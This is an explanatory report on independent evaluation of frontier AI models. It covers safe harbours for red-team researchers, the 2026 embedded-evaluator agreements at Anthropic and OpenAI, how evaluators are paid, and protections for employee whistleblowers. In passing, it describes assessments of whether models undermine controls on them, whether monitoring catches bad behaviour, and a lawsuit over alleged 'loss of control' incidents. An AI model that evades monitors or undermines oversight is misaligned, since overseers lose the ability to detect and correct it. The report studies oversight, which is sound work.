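Researchers who test a released model without an agreement can usually publish without permission, but they may lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what he called its plagiarism problem. Lost subscriptions can soon add up to hundreds of dollars.

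Fear of suspension or a lawsuit can affect research even if the company takes no action. Some researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they delayed work, shared results only with close contacts, or chose less sensitive topics. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up altogether. Meta's Llama models were popular with researchers partly because anyone could download them and test them without an account.

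The paper and its accompanying open letter asked companies for two promises. Under a "legal safe harbour", a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults, which usually require keeping the details private for about 90 days. Under a "technical safe harbour", it would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could decide who qualifies, so that companies would not choose their own critics.

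Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not keep the protection merely by claiming to be researchers, because it would depend on a person's conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Anyone who caused harm or broke the reporting rules would lose it. A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and the paper suggests that governments may need to write that protection into law.

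OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection for ordinary security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the limits remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic still reserved the right to decide for themselves whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Evaluators were still concerned about retaliation in September 2026, when they listed protection from it among the minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters.

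## The embedded evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

The evaluators wrote that letter in reply to two promises made on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei offered in "We Must Pace the Frontier" to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman made the same offer for OpenAI. By mid-November the two companies had arrangements with six organisations. The terms vary a great deal, and even METR's terms with the two companies differ.

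### What Amodei and Altman promised

Altman and Amodei both promised evaluators the access of an employee, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that week. Altman called it "employee-like access". Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI offered them "editorial independence", according to Reuters. But OpenAI wanted to agree on scope and access with assessors before any testing, and to protect sensitive information.

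"Employee-level access" is a vague promise, since a recruiter and a head of research have access to different things. It also doesn't specify what evaluators may investigate. If they find something alarming outside the agreed scope, they may need the company's permission to pursue it.

### The evaluators' five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published its reply on 18 September. More than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) by then, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

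1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No leading developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their payment depend on what they find.
2. Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact their reports only for a limited time and for a few critical reasons, such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
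4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they publish some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition makes the promise of employee-level access much more precise. Its standard is the access given to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including systems, data, tools, office space and candid one-to-one conversations with colleagues. The first condition still allows a company to pay an evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

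The signatories wanted companies to standardise such conditions, and cited the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms. They listed three early uses: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's published principles. Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without public notice, so AEF-1 apparently gives them some latitude.

Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity. All three organisations later made agreements with the companies, so the letter was partly an opening position in a negotiation.

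### The October negotiations

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. To prevent this, the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one laboratory at a time.

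According to these sources, both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters published its story the following week, so bad publicity from it cannot explain the change, although Reuters reporters may already have been asking questions.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

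Neither reply is a complete denial. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports. OpenAI could have much the same control through its right to redact confidential information if it defines "confidential" as broadly as it did in its 2025 contract excerpts.

### Anthropic's three evaluators

In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty was to test models, try to make them misbehave, and assess whether they behaved as intended. In mid-October, Anthropic still described its partnerships with evaluators other than METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

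Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the design of the neural network). METR told Reuters that its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limits.

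Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expected METR's six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

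SecureBio has the much narrower job of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A trial period is reasonable if Anthropic worries that new evaluators will misunderstand its models, but it could correct misunderstandings by commenting on a draft, without a right to block it. The approval rule also applies to the evaluators least able to resist it, since losing METR would embarrass Anthropic far more than losing a little-known newcomer. This arrangement fits Oliver's prediction that organisations give way to those they depend on, though Anthropic may also trust METR more after years of working together.

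### The rules OpenAI set for everyone

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces. Assessors who need sensitive material work in OpenAI's offices and on its devices. If direct access could expose OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, such as model weights, its own researchers may run the analysis alongside the assessors.

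OpenAI authorises certain employees to speak to assessors, and assessors can ask to speak to others. These conversations are off the record. OpenAI can redact confidential information from reports and request a delay in publication while it deals with a dangerous fault.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, receives every report unredacted and can speak to assessors privately. These private conversations partly meet the letter's third condition, and Reuters did not mention a similar provision in its account of the Anthropic–METR agreement. If an assessor and OpenAI disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group and executives have a fixed period to resolve the matter before it goes to the committee. Because the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, no outsider settles these disputes.

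OpenAI and the assessors had not finished their rules on conflicts of interest and "cool-off periods", which limit how soon an assessor can move to a competitor.

### What each of OpenAI's assessors can do

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It can choose its own priorities within that run, question versions of the model saved along the way, and read training, testing and monitoring records. As Mother Jones noted, METR had recommended in October that evaluators get access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, but it got a narrower scope. A second METR assessment, of whether OpenAI's monitoring catches bad behaviour, still had no agreed scope, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA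 intentan* (2026).

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to undermine the controls on them.
- Demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will get relevant code and training data, reinforcement learning results (including the model's reasoning and rewards), and a chance to question intermediate versions. This access covers only the models and periods that Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relies on TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering.

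Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is interviewed. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. This is a serious weakness, because an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would hesitate to go through the company.

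Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can redact evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can also publish something it heard from an employee if it establishes the same fact independently.

Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their training. It will have access to selected models, the tests and their results, and supporting documents, along with some contact with researchers. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, of how test results affect the decision to release a model. The second assessment may matter more, since good tests do little for safety if the company releases the model regardless of the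 results.

Goodfire's agreement differs from the others. Its researchers will use Goodfire's interpretability tools to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find faults and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but people outside OpenAI will learn less from it than from an audit written for them.

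### The agreements against the conditions

In the tables below, "met" means the published terms satisfy the substance of a condition, and "partly met" means they satisfy some of it. The short explanation for each mark gives the term the mark is based on.

**Anthropic's evaluators**

| Condition | METR | SecureBio | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Met: METR takes no payment and Anthropic cannot veto its findings | Not met: Anthropic must approve publication | Not disclosed: Anthropic pays, but editorial terms are unpublished |
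| 2. Differing views | Met: METR can publish conclusions that differ from Anthropic's | Partly met: adds biosecurity expertise, but needs approval to publish disagreement | Not disclosed |
| 3. Transparency | Partly met: METR can contest narrow redactions, but no right to address the board is public | Not met: Anthropic must approve publication | Not disclosed |
| 4. No retaliation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
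| 5. Employee-level access | Met: roughly equal to that of the risk assessment teams | Not met: covers one chapter of one report | Not disclosed |

**OpenAI's assessors**

| Condition | METR | Apollo | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence | Partly met: METR takes no payment, but conflict rules are unfinished | Partly met: Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but conflict rules are unfinished | Partly met: Transluce publishes independently, but conflict rules are unfinished | Not disclosed: commercial terms are unpublished |
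| 2. Differing views | Partly met: four assessors, but employees' views are off the record | Partly met: same rule | Partly met: same rule | Partly met: same rule |
| 3. Transparency | Partly met: private talks with the board committee, but OpenAI redacts | Partly met: Apollo can explain redactions, but may lose supporting evidence | Partly met: private talks with the board committee, but OpenAI redacts | Partly met: some findings published, mainly written for OpenAI |
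| 4. No retaliation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 5. Employee-level access | Partly met: one training run | Partly met: agreed models and approved staff | Partly met: selected models, tests and staff | Not disclosed: "deep access", undefined |

Some of these marks are debatable. The letter allows exceptions to employee-level access only for the data of customers and other third parties, so a strict reader would mark Anthropic's agreement with METR "partly met" because it also excludes model architecture and legal advice. The marks for METR's independence rely on *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, where METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

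According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Faculty would not meet the funding criterion, because Anthropic pays for its work.

The published terms may lack protection against retaliation because it is hard to put into a contract. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator, but it can hardly promise indefinite access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

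### First step or retreat?

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an outsider might learn what worries the staff. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

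OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote on X that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step, but it thinks a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to records a developer might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

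The agreements improve on OpenAI's earlier terms. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo can now publish two reports and explain how any redactions affect its argument.

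Even so, OpenAI has fallen short of what Altman promised. This is hard to excuse as a practical necessity, because a month earlier Anthropic, a direct competitor with similar secrets, had given METR access close to an employee's. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented its agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to meet because it does not specify how outside reviews should work.

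Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, on the grounds that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them. ITPro saw political pressure behind them, and reported that California sued OpenAI that week over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If OpenAI was mainly responding to pressure, whether it keeps its promise to deepen access may depend on how long the pressure lasts.

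### The case for confidentiality

The companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. An evaluator who learns which expensive experiments failed could save a competitor months of work without copying any files. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that let evaluators discuss its methods freely might find it harder to sue over a later theft.

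Leaks can also make AI more dangerous, because a careless developer that obtains a careful one's methods may build a more capable model without better safeguards.

Perhaps the best argument for confidentiality is that it makes deeper access possible. A company that expects everything to be published will show evaluators less and write less down. Employees who fear for their jobs may answer more candidly in off-the-record interviews.

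These arguments support redactions, short delays and a ban on passing secrets to competitors. They are a much weaker justification for a right to approve an evaluator's conclusions, because a company can remove a secret without changing the conclusion. This is harder when the secret is itself the evidence, for example if a new training method caused the dangerous behaviour. In such cases, METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly, or a board committee that reads the full report, offers at least a partial check.

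Limits on whom evaluators may interview are harder to defend. OpenAI could reasonably worry that an engineer would reveal something unrelated to the assessment, but it could train staff on what not to discuss, or log the conversations, without restricting whom evaluators interview.

Cool-off periods have a drawback too, because few people can do this work. If evaluators had to wait two months after each four-month stay at one laboratory before starting at another, those who alternated between laboratories would spend a third of their time unable to work inside either. The rule would do the most harm to small organisations whose few specialists do everything, since a large organisation can keep a separate team for each company.

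### Results by early December

Since Anthropic announced METR's new access in October, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, according to METR's list of publications. The review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings came out on 20 October, and the review of the section on automated research and development came out on 5 November. The first appeared only five days after the announcement, so it probably draws little on the six researchers' time inside the company.

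OpenAI's agreements will take longer to judge. Apollo did not announce a starting date, but even if its team began on 16 November, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. Transluce's study of release decisions is also due in 2027. METR's second assessment depends on an agreement about scope, which will be an early sign of whether OpenAI intends to widen access as it said it would.

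## Who pays evaluators, and what payment does to their findings

METR does not charge Anthropic or OpenAI for its risk assessments, Apollo Research normally asks for a fee, and Anthropic pays Faculty directly. A fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the company, but an evaluator that refuses fees needs donors, who may have interests of their own. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem was partly money and that the field needed a viable business model.

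### Four ties to a developer

The most obvious tie between evaluators and the companies they evaluate is the fee. Evaluators usually insist that payment must not depend on their findings, but this condition protects only the current payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator earns $200,000 per report and after each one has a 90 per cent chance of being hired again. It can expect nine more contracts, worth $1.8 million. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next contract to 60 per cent, the evaluator's expected future income falls by $600,000, to $1.2 million, even though the company paid for the report in full.

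An outsider could check whether payment biases findings by comparing paid and unpaid evaluators' reports on the same model. Results that bunch just below the level at which a company has promised to add safeguards would also be a warning sign. Evaluators could also publish the share of their income that each developer provides, since an evaluator can more easily risk offending a client that provides 5 per cent than one that provides 60 per cent.

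Free access and computing credits can have the same effect as a fee. Long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power, and an evaluator that gets it free may have to abandon projects if the company stops providing it. Publishing the market value of the credits would show how much support the evaluator receives. A second evaluator could buy its own access to commercially available models and repeat some of the tests.

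Evaluators who own shares in a developer lose money if a damaging report lowers the share price. Former employees are the most likely to own shares. Share ownership is the easiest tie to detect, because it leaves records and an organisation can require its staff to declare it. Shares in one developer can also bias an evaluator against its rivals, because the evaluator may gain from a harsh report on them. Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, which now works on OpenAI's training runs.

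An evaluator who hopes to join a developer in two years may avoid a reputation for being difficult, even if nobody has made an offer. That hope leaves no record unless the evaluator takes a job there. Researchers could compare what people wrote about a company shortly before joining it with what their colleagues wrote, but the field is probably too small to give a clear answer. The cool-off periods that OpenAI was negotiating in November would not help much, because they limit moves to a competitor and don't affect evaluators who hope to work for OpenAI.

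### What evaluators live on

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled funds, with some support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text by which developers charge for use) in its evaluations, research and engineering. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided them.

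METR's first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, as the research institute RAND (2024) announced. The project committed about $38 million to joint work by METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, more than four times that share. Donors may pay a commitment over several years, so the figure is not an annual budget. METR's yearly tax returns, which ProPublica collects under *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, will eventually show how much of the money arrived.

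Money is no longer METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view of fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones, and that evaluators should therefore earn a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not help evaluate it.

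Under Apollo's policy, the developer pays for testing, which seems fair but means Apollo risks losing a client. METR avoids that risk, but its policy means that charities subsidise some of the richest companies in the world. Both evaluators still depend on developers for access.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money, computing credits or both, though some decline. It has promised never to make payment depend on the results. Its published contract excerpts, which call the evaluator a "supplier", let the evaluator reuse its work for research and education but not commercially. An evaluator under such a clause could not sell the same findings to an insurer or a business customer, which would make OpenAI's money harder to replace.

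Commercial evaluators need such customers more. Vals AI, for example, tests how well models do legal, financial and other professional work. Both businesses looking to buy a model and developers looking to sell one can use the results, but buyers need to know about a model's faults, while developers would rather have a good score to advertise.

Developers can also pay through a common fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent research, including better ways to test models. The four companies and several philanthropists provided the money. A common fund weakens the link between a grant and any one company, but researchers may still avoid topics that would embarrass all the companies.

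### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what payment does to auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to choose and pay a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

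They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for the new system, leaving the rest under the old rules. The new system had three main features:

- **Random assignment.** The plants could no longer choose their auditors.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- **Re-checks.** Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings had been more accurate earned more.

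The researchers also re-checked plants under the old rules and found widespread false reporting. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when about 59 per cent did.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ).

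The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much central payment would have achieved alone. An auditor with a guaranteed fee whose work was not re-checked might have saved money by not visiting the plant.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat audit scheme to copy. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay evaluators a fixed price for each type of assessment. But the law already required the audits in Gujarat, whereas an AI company in a voluntary scheme could stop contributing if it disliked the findings.

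Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. METR, Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio specialise in different risks, so a lottery could send a biosecurity expert to look for scheming. There are also very few companies to evaluate. A Gujarat auditor who offended one plant had hundreds of others to work for. An evaluator that offends one of the five leading AI developers may lose access to a fifth of the companies it studies, even if a central fund guarantees its fees.

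Re-checks are harder for AI than for pollution. The second team would need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and enough time, and its results might differ even if both teams were honest. If two evaluators each run 500 tests on the model from the earlier example, which does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, there is a 48 per cent chance that only one of them sees the fault. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of agents. Re-checkers could still catch invented or badly recorded results, but they would find it much harder to show that an evaluator had deliberately chosen easy tests.

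Truthful reports also mattered in Gujarat because a regulator read them and could punish the plants. A more truthful report on an AI model may change nothing if the company alone decides how to respond.

### Rewarding auditors for faults they prevent

Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay AI auditors when it cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors first decide whether to invest in good testing tools. In the main example, those that invest catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and those that don't never catch one. Before any government payment, an auditor that invests makes a loss of 1, and one that doesn't breaks even.

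The companies see what their auditor has chosen and then decide whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy whoever earns more. In the important cases, society would be better off if every company took precautions, but competition leads companies to skip them unless a good auditor is watching.

In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work. Companies behave well when they face a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody and loses 1, while a poor auditor catches nobody and loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor still has nobody to catch.

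Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor a sum $g$ for each company, and taking it back if the company turns out to be unsafe and the auditor missed it. A good auditor then keeps its payment by deterring bad behaviour. Investing is worthwhile if

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2},$$

where $r_h$ and $r_l$ are the profits of good and poor auditors before the payment, and $p_l$ is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company. With the numbers above, $g$ must be more than 1. Bova and colleagues set it at 1.2, so a good auditor makes 0.2 and a poor one makes nothing. If poor auditors caught 30 per cent of unsafe companies, $g$ would have to be more than about 1.1.

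The scheme is weaker when companies ignore the auditor and cut corners anyway. A good auditor then keeps the payment only if it catches both competing companies, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Its average payment is 0.43, so it loses 0.57 overall by investing and would do better not to. A much larger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage auditors to slow companies down when the risks are too small to justify the delay.

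Like the Gujarat experiment, the model ties auditors' pay to a later check of their work. But it assumes that the government can make companies accept an auditor and can discover what the auditor missed. A public accident like the Hugging Face break-in would reveal a missed fault, but a dangerous tendency that has not yet caused harm might stay hidden for years. The scheme also works less well with 10 companies than with 50, and only five developers are at the frontier. Finally, the model covers auditors who do poor work because they have not invested in it, but leaves out those who hope for a job at the company or fear losing access to it.

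### Proposed rules on conflicts of interest

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a profession of private auditors, some commercial and some nonprofit, with deep access to developers' secrets. They propose four safeguards for its independence:

1. Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
2. Standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
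3. People wait for a period before moving from a developer to an auditor, or from an auditor to a developer.
4. The field urgently explores ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The third rule would reduce the temptation of a future job. Like OpenAI's cool-off periods, it would also bar some scarce specialists from work they could do. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, so they would need a waiting period short enough to allow that.

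They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit companies listed in the United States. It could punish poor work, for instance by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation, so an evaluator that softened its findings to keep one client would risk losing all its clients.

The paper has 48 authors, including employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, whose organisations would probably get more work if companies and governments adopted its rules. That interest doesn't make the rules wrong, and several of them would restrict the authors' own careers. The author list also shows how small the field is, since many of the people best qualified to write rules for evaluators are evaluators themselves.

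### Shared funders, staff and outlook

In late November, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) questioned whether the evaluators were independent. It traced the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the coalition behind September's five conditions. According to the paper, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival.

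One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds help support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

Some of METR's donors also have links to Anthropic. In 2021, Anthropic named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in its first funding round and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR lists among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded. An evaluator that refuses money from developers and their employees can still receive money from the developers' investors.

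Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine the same network with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies. He expects evaluators to reply that some donors have given their shares to charity or that some employees have sold theirs, but he thinks the overall structure matters more than any individual's motives.

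His evidence shows that the ties exist, but not that they have changed any findings. To show that, he would need to compare reports by evaluators with and without such ties. Evaluators could also be biased toward alarming results. People who fund METR because they fear a catastrophe may welcome such results, and its researchers may share that fear. An evaluator whose donors include an investor in Anthropic and whose staff worry about human extinction could be biased in either direction, which is a good reason for it to publish the methods and data behind its conclusions.

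The charge about shared outlook may be harder to answer than the one about money. People who have worked in the same laboratories, read the same research and have the same friends may overlook the same risks. Rules on fees or shareholdings would not correct that, but evaluators from other backgrounds, such as medicine or aviation safety, might.

### Whether evaluation serves the companies

Other critics think evaluation helps the companies even when it is honest. In their view, companies should have to prove that a dangerous technology is safe before they develop it. Evaluators instead look for proof of danger, and companies carry on if they find none. Since current tests cannot establish that a model is safe, a report of no danger may reassure the public more than it should. The companies also get expert testing at little or no cost and a respected evaluator to name at launch. These critics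 also fear that evaluation diverts money and talent from campaigns for binding laws. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's terms, evaluation could reduce the pressure for a law by making voluntary measures look adequate.

METR has tried to limit how much credit companies can take from its evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI were informal pilots and that it had no formal auditing arrangement with either company. Barnes told an interviewer that this work was not meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave METR no formal permission to warn anyone. METR gave a similar warning about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

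Defenders of evaluation also argue that lawmakers can require audits more readily if somebody already knows how to do them. They point out that financial regulators recruit from banks, just as evaluators recruit from AI companies, because few other people understand the work. Independent funding has let METR choose its own research. Much of what the public knows about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July came from METR and Redwood Research.

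These replies answer the complaint about staff better than the complaint about legitimacy. A former OpenAI employee can write a severe report on OpenAI, but METR's disclaimers probably reach fewer people than a developer's announcement that METR has tested its model. Evaluators' contracts could, for example, require any company that mentions an assessment to include the evaluator's short statement of what the assessment did not cover.

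## Employees who criticise their own company

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and those employees usually have more to lose than the evaluators do.

### What an employee can lose

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. An employee who leaves 18 months into a $4 million grant that vests over four years keeps the $1.5 million that has vested and loses the other $2.5 million, whether they resigned in protest or were dismissed. Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private, because the company decides who may take part in its occasional share sales. A stock market listing like Anthropic's removes much of that control.

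Employees who break confidentiality rules risk dismissal and a lawsuit. At an AI company, explaining a safety concern can mean revealing a trade secret. For example, an engineer who thinks a new model design is dangerous may be unable to explain why without describing the design.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that is true and reveals no secrets. Former employees who break one may lose whatever the company offered them for signing. If the agreement is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a former employee who stays quiet has no complaints or has promised not to voice them.

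A dismissed employee immediately loses their salary and unvested shares, and a foreign employee may also lose their visa. Most employers in California can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company in future.

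The journalist Kelsey Piper explained in *Vox* that month why he had faced such a choice. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares. The employee in the example could therefore have lost the remaining $1.5 million too, although it was payment for work already done.

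Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. *Vox* then published OpenAI documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company similar powers. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause, told former employees they would keep their vested shares, and released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. The threat may have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because few would risk that much money.

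In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to:

- end agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks
- provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff criticise the company publicly if they protect trade secrets
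- refrain from punishing employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

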